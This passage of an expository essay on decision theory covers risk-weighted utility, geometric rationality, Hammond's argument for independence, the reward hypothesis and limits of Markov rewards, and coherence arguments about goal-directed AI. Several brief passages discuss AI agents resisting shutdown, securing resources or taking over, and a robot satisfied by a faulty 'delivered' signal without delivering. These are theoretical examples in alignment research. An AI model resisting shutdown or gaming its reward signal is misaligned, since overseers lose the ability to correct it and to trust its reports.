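The risk function never decreases, and it runs from $r(0)=0$ to $r(1)=1$. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that $r(p)=p$ gives ordinary expected utility and $r(p)=\sqrt{p}$ gives a risk-seeking agent. A cautious agent might have $r(p)=p^2$, which gives a gain with probability $1/2$ a weight of only $1/4$.

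This is enough to explain Nadia's choices. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, as in the model that Thoma and Weisberg (2017) examine in *Risk writ large*, and let $r(p)=p^2$.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.09 | $0.99^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.9901$ |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.20 | $0.10^2 + 0.10^2 = 0.02$ |
| D | 0.11 | $0.11^2 = 0.0121$ |

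This gives the modeller an extra function to estimate. A single cautious choice could come from either the agent's utility flattening out or its risk function being steep, so the modeller needs to see more choices to tell them apart.

The modeller also has to decide how many gambles to evaluate together. Suppose an agent with $r(p)=p^2$ can take a bet with an even chance of gaining 2.9 units of utility or losing 1. The bet scores $-1 + 0.25 \times 3.9 = -0.025$, so the agent refuses. But two such bets together have a 25% chance of gaining 5.8, a 50% chance of gaining 1.9 and a 25% chance of losing 2. The pair scores $-2 + 0.75^2 \times 3.9 + 0.25^2 \times 3.9$, or about 0.44, so the agent accepts. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the sum of its winnings would make the same decision whether it evaluated the bets separately or together.

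This matters for the Allais choices because someone who wins a million dollars still faces a future full of gambles, so the prize isn't really a final outcome. Thoma and Weisberg argue that Buchak's theory should apply to everything the agent cares about. They also argue that when the Allais gambles are described at that scale in one natural way, an agent who follows her model seeks risk instead of avoiding it. If they are right, the theory explains the paradox only when we ignore the rest of Nadia's life.

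### A parent with one treat

Buchak's theory can't represent every preference that violates independence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* discusses an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a fair coin for it than give it to either child outright. On expected utility theory, the toss scores halfway between giving the treat to Abbie and giving it to Ben, so it can't be better than both. Buchak's risk function doesn't help, because a gamble's risk-weighted score also lies between the utilities of its worst and best outcomes.

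Garrabrant's "geometric rationality" can represent her preference. It uses the geometric expectation, which *The Geometric Expectation* describes as a weighted average that multiplies where an ordinary average adds:

$$G[f] = \prod_x f(x)^{P(x)}$$

Gamblers who follow the Kelly rule, a method for deciding how much of their money to stake, maximise the geometric expectation of their wealth. This alone is compatible with all four axioms, because it ranks bets exactly as an expected utility maximiser would if its utility were the logarithm of its wealth. Garrabrant departs from the axioms by taking an ordinary average over outcomes first and a geometric average over several utility functions afterwards:

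$$V(L) = \prod_i \Big(\sum_x P_L(x)\,u_i(x)\Big)^{w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and the utilities can't be negative. The mother has one utility function for each child, worth 1 if that child gets the treat and 0 otherwise, each with weight one half. Giving the treat to either child for certain scores $\sqrt{1 \times 0} = 0$, while the coin toss scores $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$.

Anyone who uses this method has to explain where zero belongs, because shifting utilities up or down can change the agent's choices, which it never does for a VNM agent. If we add 1 to Abbie's utility in every outcome, a lottery that gives her the treat with probability $p$ scores $\sqrt{(1+p)(1-p)}$. This is highest when $p$ is zero, so the mother would give the treat to Ben every time. One reader of *The Geometric Expectation* noticed a similar problem with money. An even chance of gaining one cent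 or $100 has a geometric expectation of $1, which makes it look like a poor bet. For someone who already has $1,000, the geometric expectation of total wealth is about $1,048.81, which is much more sensible.

### When preferences depend on a missed chance

Garrabrant also applies the idea to a married couple deciding where to live. She prefers Atlanta and he prefers Boston, but he may get a job in California that he would love. Suppose they have the following utilities, weighted equally.

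| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| His | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Without California, Boston scores $\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 2$ and Atlanta about 1.7, so they choose Boston. Now suppose he has an 80% chance of getting the job, and they will go to California if he does. With Atlanta as the fallback, her expected utility is 1.4 and his is 8.2, for a score of about 3.4. With Boston as the fallback, hers is 1 and his is 8.8, for a score of about 3.0. They now choose Atlanta, because he already has a good chance of getting what he wants, and it is fair to let her have the city she prefers if he doesn't get the job.

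Economies can behave similarly without anyone valuing fairness because, as *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* notes, people who spend money preparing for an event have less influence if it never happens. In the hypothetical town that may flood, the choice between a library and a theatre can depend on how likely the flood was. Suppose the people who want a library have €120,000 and spend €1,000 on sandbags for each percentage point of flood risk, while the people who want a theatre have €100,000 and spend nothing on flood preparation. The weather then stays dry. If the risk was 10%, the first group has €110,000 left and can outbid the second for the building site. If the risk was 30%, the first group has only €90,000 left, and the town gets a theatre.

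### Paying to avoid free information

An agent like this runs into trouble when it has to make a decision after some of the uncertainty is resolved. Suppose the mother tosses her coin and it comes up for Abbie. If she now considers only the options still open to her, she prefers tossing again to giving Abbie the treat for certain. The same is true after every toss, so neither child ever gets the treat. If each toss costs her a cent, she will also run out of money.

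Nadia has a different problem. Suppose she has to choose between A and B, and the organiser of the draw offers to let her wait for free until he announces whether her ticket is above 89. If it is 89 or below, she gets $1 million whatever she chooses. If it is above 89, she can have $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. With the utilities and risk function above, the gamble scores $2 \times (10/11)^2$, or about 1.65, and the certain $1 million scores 1, so she would take the gamble.

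Nadia can work this out in advance. Waiting amounts to choosing A, which she values at 0.9901, while choosing now secures B, which she values at 1. She would therefore pay $1,000 to choose before the announcement, as long as $999,000 is worth more than 0.9901 to her. She ends up with $999,000, although she could have waited for free and taken the million in either case. Free information of this kind never makes an expected utility maximiser worse off by its own estimate, since it can always ignore what it learns.

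A different risk function would only move the conflict from one choice problem to the other. In the version in Thoma (2017), *Advice for the Steady*, the agent prefers the certain million once the organiser has announced that the ticket is above 89. This agrees with its original preference between A and B, but in the other problem it ends up with D, although it originally preferred C. After the announcement, the remaining choice is identical in both problems, so an agent that makes the same choice in both must depart from one of its original preferences.

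### Hammond's argument

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond turned this difficulty into an argument for independence. He represented decisions as trees in which the agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) restates his main assumption, which he calls consequentialism. It says that what an agent ends up choosing in a tree should depend only on which lotteries over consequences the tree makes available, and that the same should hold for any part of the tree the agent has yet to go through.

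To see how independence follows, take any lotteries $p$, $q$ and $r$ and a probability $\alpha$, and compare two trees:

- In the first tree, the agent chooses at the start between $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ and $\alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$.
- In the second tree, chance moves first. With probability $1-\alpha$ the agent gets $r$. Otherwise it chooses between $p$ and $q$.

Planning to pick $p$ in the second tree gives the agent $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$, and planning to pick $q$ gives it $\alpha q + (1-\alpha) r$. Both trees therefore offer the same lotteries, so the agent has to make matching choices in them. But when the agent reaches its choice in the second tree, only $p$ and $q$ remain, and it must choose as if they had been its only options from the start. It therefore prefers $p$ to $q$ exactly when it prefers the mixture containing $p$ to the one containing $q$, which is the independence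 axiom. The argument does not establish continuity, so Hammond adds it as a separate axiom. Without continuity, an agent could still have lexicographic goals.

The weak point is the assumption that an agent should treat what remains of a tree as if it were the whole tree. Someone who thinks missed chances matter will reject it. Thoma argues that the proof combines two requirements that rest on different ideas of choosing well. On one idea, an agent should do well by her preferences among the options still open, so Nadia makes no mistake when she gambles after the announcement, against her original plan. On the other, an agent should do well by her preferences among the lotteries available at the start, so Nadia ought to take the million, even though she would now rather gamble. Neither idea by itself gives her a reason to satisfy independence.

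Thoma concludes that the axiom binds only agents who want their choice dispositions to stay stable over time and across situations. This seems logically right to me, and it may suit modellers better than philosophers, because engineers often want machines whose choices are stable and can design them that way. But they can't assume that someone else's machine also makes stable choices.

### Ways out

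An agent that violates independence can protect itself by planning for its later choices. Nadia does this when she predicts that she will gamble and pays to prevent it. The mother could ask a neighbour to toss the coin and hand over the treat before she can change her mind. Such planning avoids unpleasant surprises, but the agent spends resources restraining itself and may refuse useful information.

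The agent could also stick to its original plan. The mother gives Abbie the treat, and if Ben complains, she can answer that he has had his chance. Nadia waits for the announcement and takes the million, which costs her nothing. The couple who miss out on California go to Atlanta and won't pay anyone to send them to Boston instead. The town in the flood example sticks to its plan automatically, because the people who wanted the library have already spent their money.

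The drawback is that the agent's choices now depend on events that never happened. To predict where the couple will move, we need to know that he once had an 80% chance of a job in California. Nadia also has to turn down a gamble she would prefer if she considered only the outcomes that are still possible.

It may not be clear where the plan begins, either. The couple might never have discussed Atlanta and Boston before the job fell through, in which case they have to work out what they would have agreed. Hammond has also argued recently that real decision trees grow in ways nobody can list in advance, and an agent can't have planned for possibilities it had not thought of.

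Finally, the modeller can redescribe the outcomes. If Nadia considers "nothing, after turning down a sure million" worse than plain "nothing", she may satisfy the axioms. With utilities of 1 and 2 for the two prizes, she prefers B to A if the new outcome has a utility below −9. The mother may likewise distinguish between a child who gets the treat from a fair toss and one who gets it because she chose that child.

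Redescribing the outcomes sometimes gives a better account of what the agent cares about, but it is less convincing if the outcomes differ only in name. Nadia might make her choice at the end of her life, with the draw held after her death and the money going to children who will never know about the draw. She wouldn't be around to feel disappointed, yet she might choose the same way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* allows her to care about having run an avoidable risk, but Thoma thinks we can still imagine someone who cares only about money and has the Allais preferences.

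Redescription also breaks the usual method of measuring utility. To find the utility of "Ben gets the treat and chance played no part", we would have to offer the mother a lottery with that outcome as a prize. No such lottery is possible, because chance would then have played a part. An agent with complete preferences over lotteries would still have to rank this impossible one. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory avoids this difficulty because its agents rank propositions instead of lotteries, but it generally leaves the agents' probabilities undetermined.

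### Planning one step at a time

Violating independence also makes planning harder. The standard method, dynamic programming, starts at the last step, finds the best action in each state, and works back to the beginning. At each stage the planner needs only the values of the states that might come next, so it does not have to compare whole policies.

Nadia's choice between A and B shows how the method fails. A planner working backwards would start with the choice after the announcement and select the gamble, since 1.65 is more than 1. It would then keep that choice fixed, go back to the start and arrive at a plan worth 0.9901. The best plan, to take the million, is worth 1, but the planner would already have discarded it.

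Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, worked out which criteria allow exact planning of this kind. They considered an agent that receives a reward at each of a fixed number of steps and judges a policy by the probability distribution of its total reward. The criterion has to meet two conditions:

- Mixing two distributions with a third must not reverse the agent's preference between them. This is a form of independence, and it allows the planner to settle each branch without looking at the others.
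- Adding the same amount to every total must not reverse the agent's preference either. The planner can then choose the next action without knowing how much reward the agent has already collected.

Marthe and colleagues prove that, among criteria that vary continuously with the distribution, only the average and the exponential utilities qualify, apart from other formulas that rank policies in the same way. An exponential utility has the form

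$$U_\lambda = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]$$

where $R$ is the total reward. The agent avoids risk when $\lambda$ is negative and seeks it when $\lambda$ is positive, and as $\lambda$ approaches zero the formula approaches the average. With $\lambda = -0.1$, an even chance of delivering ten more parcels or none is worth about 3.8 certain parcels, whether the robot has already delivered none or fifty. If the agent discounts later rewards, even exponential utilities fail, unless the planner changes the criterion from step to step.

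This class is much narrower than the class of VNM agents. Suppose a robot wants only to deliver at least ten parcels by the end of the day, so its utility is 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the last hour it can deliver two parcels for certain or take an even chance of five or none. It should choose the certain two if it has already delivered eight, but gamble if it has delivered five. This goal satisfies all four axioms but not the second condition above.

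Marthe and colleagues show that the class is no larger for planners that track the entire distribution of future rewards instead of a single average. Such planners are more useful for evaluating a policy that has already been chosen. If the planner approximates each distribution by a fixed number of points, the error in a measure such as the average of the worst 10% of totals grows no faster than the square of the number of steps. In a test with a chain of 70 steps and 1,000 points, the error grew at about that rate.

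The robot that needs ten parcels can plan exactly if its state includes a running total. With 20 possible locations and up to 100 parcels, it then has to plan over 2,020 combinations of location and total instead of 20 locations, and Marthe and colleagues note that such methods still need much more computation in practice. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) combines a similar running record, which it calls a stock, with planning over whole distributions.

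A running total doesn't help Nadia, because whichever pair of options she faces, she has won nothing yet when she hears that her ticket is above 89. Some other criteria that violate independence are easier to handle. To maximise the average of the worst 10% of totals, for example, a planner can try different cut-offs for what counts as a bad total, solve an ordinary expected utility problem for each, and keep the best policy it finds. The agent then has to stick to the cut-off chosen at the start, even if it would choose a different one halfway through.

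## Goals that judge a whole history at once

A robot that wants to deliver at least ten parcels by the end of the day satisfies all four axioms, because they let an agent assign any values to whole histories. But the value of a delivery at noon depends on how many others the robot makes that day. If it makes ten in total, it would have missed its goal without the noon delivery, whereas if it makes twelve, it would have met the goal anyway. Most planning and learning methods need a score for each step, so a modeller needs to know when such scores exist.

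In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton suggested that we can describe any goal as maximising the expected sum of a number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. This is called the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which preferences fit this description.

### The extra axiom

If rewards can depend on everything that has happened so far, the hypothesis is trivially true of any VNM agent. The reward for a step $t$ after a history $h$ is just the change in utility:

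$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ followed by $t$. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but calculating them may require remembering all of it.

A Markov reward depends only on the current step. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let $A$ and $B$ be lotteries over histories, and let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery in which $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. For each step $t$ there must be a number $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every $A$ and $B$,

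$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

The axiom is easier to understand in terms of utilities. Taking the expected utility of both sides and rearranging gives

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big)$$

Putting $t$ in front of two futures can therefore shrink the gap between them, but it must shrink every gap by the same factor. If $\gamma(t)=1$, an agent with an even chance of either future doesn't mind which one $t$ delays.

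Now let $B$ be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to 0. Then $t \cdot B$ is just $t$. If we write $r(t)$ for the utility of $t$ alone, we get

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences can be represented this way exactly when they satisfy the four VNM axioms and the new one. The preferences also determine the discount. If $\gamma$ is always 1, the agent adds up its rewards, and if $\gamma$ is a constant below 1, it discounts later rewards at a steady rate. If $\gamma(t)=0$ at some step, nothing after that step affects the utility.

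The customer who cancels after two late parcels in a row violates the axiom. Suppose each late parcel costs the delivery company €1 in refunds, and a second one in a row costs another €10 because the company loses the customer. Compare two pairs of futures, first by themselves and then after a late parcel:

| Futures | Gap by themselves | Gap after a late parcel | $\gamma(\text{late})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
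| On time, or late | €1 | €11 | 11 |
| On time twice, or on time then late | €1 | €1 | 1 |

No single value of $\gamma(\text{late})$ fits both rows, so no Markov reward describes the company's goal. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state. If the state records whether the last parcel was late, "late after late" becomes a separate kind of step with a reward of −11.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) develops this repair into a theory. The agent carries a summary of the past, updates it at each step, and ranks pairs of a summary and a plan. If one way of continuing is at least as good as another in every possible next state, given the updated summary, the agent must also rank it at least as high now. This helps more when the summary is small. The company needs one yes-or-no fact and the ten-parcel robot needs a count, but some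 goals depend on every detail of the past.

### Rewards with a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from a more familiar idea, memorylessness. If an agent prefers one future to another, it must still prefer it after any past that leads to the same state. Together with the VNM axioms, this gives

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(h)$$

where $m(t)$ is a positive multiplier that may be larger than 1. A modeller then needs two numbers for each possible step instead of one for each possible history.

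The multiplier allows some preferences that a plain sum of rewards can't represent. Suppose a courier can sign one of two contracts. The first pays a €2 bonus and then 10% of the price of each job, while the second pays a €1 bonus and then the full price. If no jobs follow, the first contract is better, and a €10 job is better than a €5 job under either contract. Yet the first contract followed by the €10 job pays €3, while the second followed by the €5 job pays €6. A plain sum of rewards would have to rank the first combination higher, because both of its parts are better.

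The exponential utilities from the previous section also have this form. Suppose a robot's utility is $1-e^{-0.1R}$, where $R$ is the number of parcels it delivers. Each delivery then has a reward of about 0.095 and a multiplier of about 0.905.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to remove the multiplier. If two lotteries each have a branch with the same probability and the same past, replacing that past with another in both lotteries must not change which lottery the agent prefers, even if their other branches differ. This forces $m(t)=1$ for every step, so the agent can improve each part of a history without looking at the rest.

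The two papers come close to proving the same theorem. Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom is equivalent to additivity if $\gamma$ is always 1. They also say that it is equivalent to memorylessness if $\gamma$ can be any nonnegative number, but zero has to be excluded because a step with $\gamma(t)=0$ makes the agent indifferent between futures it would otherwise rank, which memorylessness forbids. The main disagreement is about what counts as a sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat the multiplier as a second signal, so they conclude that reward alone may be insufficient, while Bowling and colleagues treat it as a discount and include it in the hypothesis.

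*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also derives a reward and a variable discount from the VNM axioms and some further conditions. It applies the independence axiom only to chance events in the environment, so the agent can still value randomness in its own choices.

Some agents care only about where they end up. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example, in contrast to gymnastics, where the whole performance matters. The utility of a history is then $\phi(\text{end})-\phi(\text{start})$, where $\phi$ assigns a number to each state, so a history that ends where it started has zero utility. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes what can go wrong when extra rewards lack this property. A runner who rewards herself for beating yesterday's time, with no penalty for getting slower, can collect the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and speeding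 up.

### Two objectives with different discounts

An agent may have several goals that each fit a Markov reward and still be unable to combine them into a single Markov reward. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) describes an agent that chooses between work and play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3. The agent discounts play by a factor of 0.5 per day and work by 0.9, because the benefits of work last. It weights the two objectives equally and adds their values.

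| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent plans again tomorrow with equal weights, it faces the same table and decides to play for one more day. It does this every day and so plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

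The mistake is to reset the weights. Seen from the first day, the two objectives matter equally only on that day. Each day that passes multiplies the weight of work relative to play by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$:

| Days from now | Weight of work | Weight of play | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 5.83 |

With tomorrow's weights of 0.9 and 0.5, working for ever is worth 2.70 and playing for one more day is worth 2.68, so the agent would keep to its plan.

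Pitis proves that the problem is general. He assumes that each objective and the combination satisfy the VNM axioms, that the agent ranks tomorrow's actions the same way today and tomorrow, and that it is indifferent between two options whenever all its objectives value them equally. John Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant. Delaying everything by a day multiplies each term in that sum by its own discount. A Markov reward for the combination would have to multiply the whole sum by a single discount, which is possible only if the objectives share one. The same problem could affect a household robot that serves a patient person and an impatient one.

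The repair again adds information to the state. After each step, the agent multiplies the weight of each objective by that objective's discount and stores the results in the state. This takes one number per objective, however long the history. In the example, counting the days would be enough, because both discounts are constant.

But an agent that carries its weights forward lets its first day decide everything. If it later comes to value play more, the old weights still bind it. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the agent mixes the weights it has carried forward with fresh ones at each step. He tested this on a version of the example in which the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play:

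| Share of the old weights that the agent keeps | What it does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 90% | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 100% | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

Keeping 90% gives the first day almost all it could have had while still letting later preferences count. Pitis does not claim that any particular share is correct, and the axioms probably cannot settle it, since they apply to preferences at one moment.

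### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

If the goal is a single policy that picks a definite action in each state, a Markov reward can always express it by giving 1 for the action the policy picks and −1 for any other. Expressing a goal is harder when the reward also has to rank other policies correctly. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this ranking matters in practice because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to guide the choice among imperfect ones.

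Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered goals that divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and found some that no Markov reward can express. In a version of one of their examples, the delivery robot travels back and forth between a north and a south depot, and can take a red or a blue road from each. Its owner wants to keep both roads in use, so the robot should take a different road in each direction.

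The robot visits the depots in the same order whatever it does, so a policy's value is one number for its choice in the north plus another for its choice in the south. Red in the north and blue in the south must be worth more than red in both, so blue must score higher than red in the south. But blue in the north and red in the south must be worth more than blue in both, so red must score higher than blue in the south. No reward satisfies both conditions. If the state records the last road the robot took, a reward for switching roads satisfies them.

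Goals that combine several rewards are often harder to repair. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum. This excludes most lexicographic goals, many criteria that judge whole lotteries, and a simple idea of fairness. Suppose a robot can make ten deliveries across two districts, and its owner judges it by the district it serves less. Five deliveries to each district score 5, and ten to either one score 0. No weighted sum ranks the even split above both alternatives, for the same reason that none favoured a fair division of the ten cakes.

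Other instructions concern what an agent could have done, such as Skalse and Abate's example, "you should always be able to return to the start state". A robot might obey this without ever returning. If its owner has a complete map, they can find every place with no way back and penalise the robot for going there. But if a bridge closes, the owner needs a new list of places for the same instruction. Skalse and Abate show that ordinary rewards typically can't express such goals.

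A modeller can also state the goal in a richer language, such as linear temporal logic, which adds words like "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. The delivery company could write "always, if a parcel is late, the next one is on time", and the agent would maximise the probability that this sentence is true. The sentence is either true or false of a whole history, so one lapse in a year counts as much as fifty. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal and finds none that is both more expressive than all the others and easy to optimise. Linear temporal logic and reward machines, which attach rewards to a small memory of past events, can each express goals that the other cannot.

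Reward may also be a poor description of living things. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts Bowling and colleagues' theorem, but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed process. A bacterium seeks food and regulates its acidity, and both aims help it survive long enough to reproduce.

### A utility function for any behaviour

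Valuing whole histories also has a cost that better planning methods can't remove, which is that the utility function may stop meaning anything. Take any policy $\pi$ that picks a definite action after every possible past, and define

$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ picks}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets a utility of 1 for certain, and no policy can do better. Every such agent therefore maximises expected utility, even a robot that only twitches. This works in general only if the utility function scores the whole history. If the robot instead earned a point for each action that matches $\pi$, it might deviate once to avoid being shut down and so earn more points later.

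A utility function like this is also no shorter than a list of everything the agent would do. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no choices has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible histories, and a utility function over histories can give each one a separate value. A modeller who learned a thousand of these values would know nothing about the other 24. If the utility is a sum of rewards for the separate steps, 20 numbers are enough, one for each possible answer to each choice. A modeller who knew the values of the history with no yes answers and the ten histories with exactly one could then work out the value of every other history. With thirty choices, there are more than a billion histories but only 60 rewards.

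Requiring goals to be sums of rewards leaves fewer possible explanations of an agent's behaviour, but this alone does not rule out trivial ones. A reward of 1 for the action the twitching robot takes and −1 for any other is a Markov reward, and it also makes the robot's twitching optimal.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that coherence alone doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. He accepted that very capable agents can be expected to gather resources and resist being switched off if they want to bring about certain results, but the axioms don't require an agent to want any. When an agent can predict everything that will happen, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking of histories, and it would be very surprising if transitivity were enough to show that a machine will try to take over the world.

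If the twitching robot breaks down, the utility function we built from its behaviour assigns 1 to the history in which it breaks down at exactly that moment, so the robot has no reason to protect itself. A robot whose goal was to twitch as many times as possible would have such a reason, and might try to secure a power supply.

Shah thinks developers will probably build goal-directed systems, but the reasons to expect this have to come from elsewhere, such as what people want machines for or how they train them. One critic objected that training would quickly eliminate a preference for going round in circles, because training that scores results penalises wasted effort. That seems right, but it is an argument about training, and it applies only to the extent that the training scores results.

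### Utilities over states of the world

One way to give the theory some content is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on how the agent got there. A love of trading can then no longer explain why Maurice pays €1 to end up with the ticket he started with, so he would have to prefer being poorer.

This works only if the state leaves out a log of the agent's actions, since otherwise a state can contain as much detail as a history. Even then, one observation is weak evidence of a goal, because the agent may have wanted to end up wherever it did. The evidence is much stronger if the agent reaches the same place from many starting points and finds a way round when somebody blocks its path.

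Assuming that an agent cares only about states excludes some sensible goals. A gymnast cares how she gets from the start of a routine to the end. Someone might enjoy a meal so much that they would pay to be hungry again and eat another. The axioms don't require an agent to care only about states, so anyone who uses this assumption to predict what a machine will do has to defend it separately.

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts utility functions more finely, by the part of the agent model they apply to:

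| What the utility depends on | Example | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| States of the environment | Paperclip maximiser | As many paperclips as possible |
| Observations | Virtual reality bot | A perfect virtual world to look at |
| Internal states | Happiness bot | To feel happy |
| Actions | Twitch-bot | To twitch |

A utility function can also mix these types. According to *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a person who wants the best results for everyone but refuses to break certain rules values both states and actions.

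The differences matter for prediction. A delivery robot that values parcels being at customers' doors has to take them there, while one that values seeing "delivered" on its screen may be just as satisfied if a faulty scanner shows the word without a delivery. The two may behave identically until the scanner breaks, so a modeller who has only seen it working can't tell which goal a robot has.

### Goals simpler than the behaviour they explain

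The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees with Shah that the axioms don't imply goal-directed behaviour. On Kosoy's reading, the argument Shah criticised was instead meant to show that expected utility is the right way to model a goal-directed agent. Kosoy thinks even this claim has little content without further constraints, and that the assumptions of the VNM theorem are not good enough for studying goal-directed behaviour. To exclude trivial cases, Kosoy suggests requiring the utility function and the agent's initial beliefs to have short descriptions. Attributing a goal to a system is useful only if it gives a shorter account of what the system does.

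Suppose a robot drives through a city with 20 roads, each of which may be open or closed, and has to turn left or right at the depot. There are 1,048,576 combinations of open and closed roads, so a table of its choices, with one bit per combination, takes about 131 kilobytes. If a map, a planner and the goal "get the parcel to the door" fit into ten kilobytes and predict every turn, the goal is part of a much better explanation than the table. The utility function that gives 1 to whatever the robot does contains the entire table, so it is no shorter. For the twitching robot, "it twitches" is already as short as any explanation in terms of goals.

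This test improves on the previous restriction because it doesn't require goals to be about states. But its answer is a matter of degree and depends on the language we use for the descriptions. "Never lie" is a very short rule for choosing actions, yet it would be extremely complicated to write as a utility function over states of the world. Many people seem to follow rules of this kind, so a modeller who looks only for simple utilities over states would misunderstand them. Abel and Ho note that accounts of preferences have so far paid little attention to description length.

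Supporters of the simplicity test reply that simple goals and beliefs often predict people better than simple rules do, especially in unfamiliar situations where they have time to think. They expect the same of very capable machines. This prediction could turn out to be false, whereas no behaviour could refute the claim that a machine maximises some utility function over histories.

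## Goals that change with the context

A short description of an agent's goal helps a modeller mainly because it should still apply when the agent moves to a new task. The VNM theorem assumes that the agent ranks lotteries the same way in every context, meaning the menu, task or framing of a choice. But sensible people sometimes change their ranking when the menu changes, and language models change theirs when the task changes.

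### The last apple

The standard example comes from Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest would like the apple in the fruit basket, but it is the last one, so she politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. No single ranking of "nothing" and "an apple" can produce both choices.

Most people wouldn't call the guest irrational, because they know the rule of good manners that explains what she does. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without knowing something about the objectives, values or norms behind them.

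A menu can also carry information. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) retells another of Sen's examples, in which a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea. He would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered him a choice of tea or cocaine. He would like tea just as much, but he would have learned something about his host from the offer of cocaine.

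Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that the act of choosing and the identity of the chooser may matter too. The guest might happily eat the last apple if her host put it on her plate. Someone who buys the government's newspaper when several are on sale might refuse to read it if the government had banned all the others.

### Writing the context into the outcome

The usual fix is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Bossert and Suzumura distinguish four outcomes in the tea example, and we can assign these outcomes utilities that match the man's ranking.

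| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Tea in a house without cocaine | 10 |
| Staying at home | 5 |
| Tea in a house with cocaine | 2 |
| Taking cocaine | 0 |

Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that his host keeps cocaine. An invitation to tea is then worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2$, so he goes. Once the host has offered him cocaine, tea is worth only 2, so he stays at home. The same utility function explains both choices, and only his beliefs have changed.

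The apple example needs a different kind of detail, because the guest learns nothing from the second apple. The modeller has to treat "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" as separate outcomes, and rank "taking nothing" between them.

Bossert and Suzumura prefer to keep the original outcomes and add a list of forbidden choices. The guest always ranks taking an apple above taking nothing, but the list forbids taking an apple when it is the only one. They also prove when a single ranking and a given list can explain an agent's choices. Say that $x$ beats $y$ if the agent chooses $x$ from some menu on which $y$ is also permitted, and that if $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$, then $x$ beats $z$. The explanation works exactly when the agent is willing to choose, from each menu, any permitted option that beats every permitted option on that menu.

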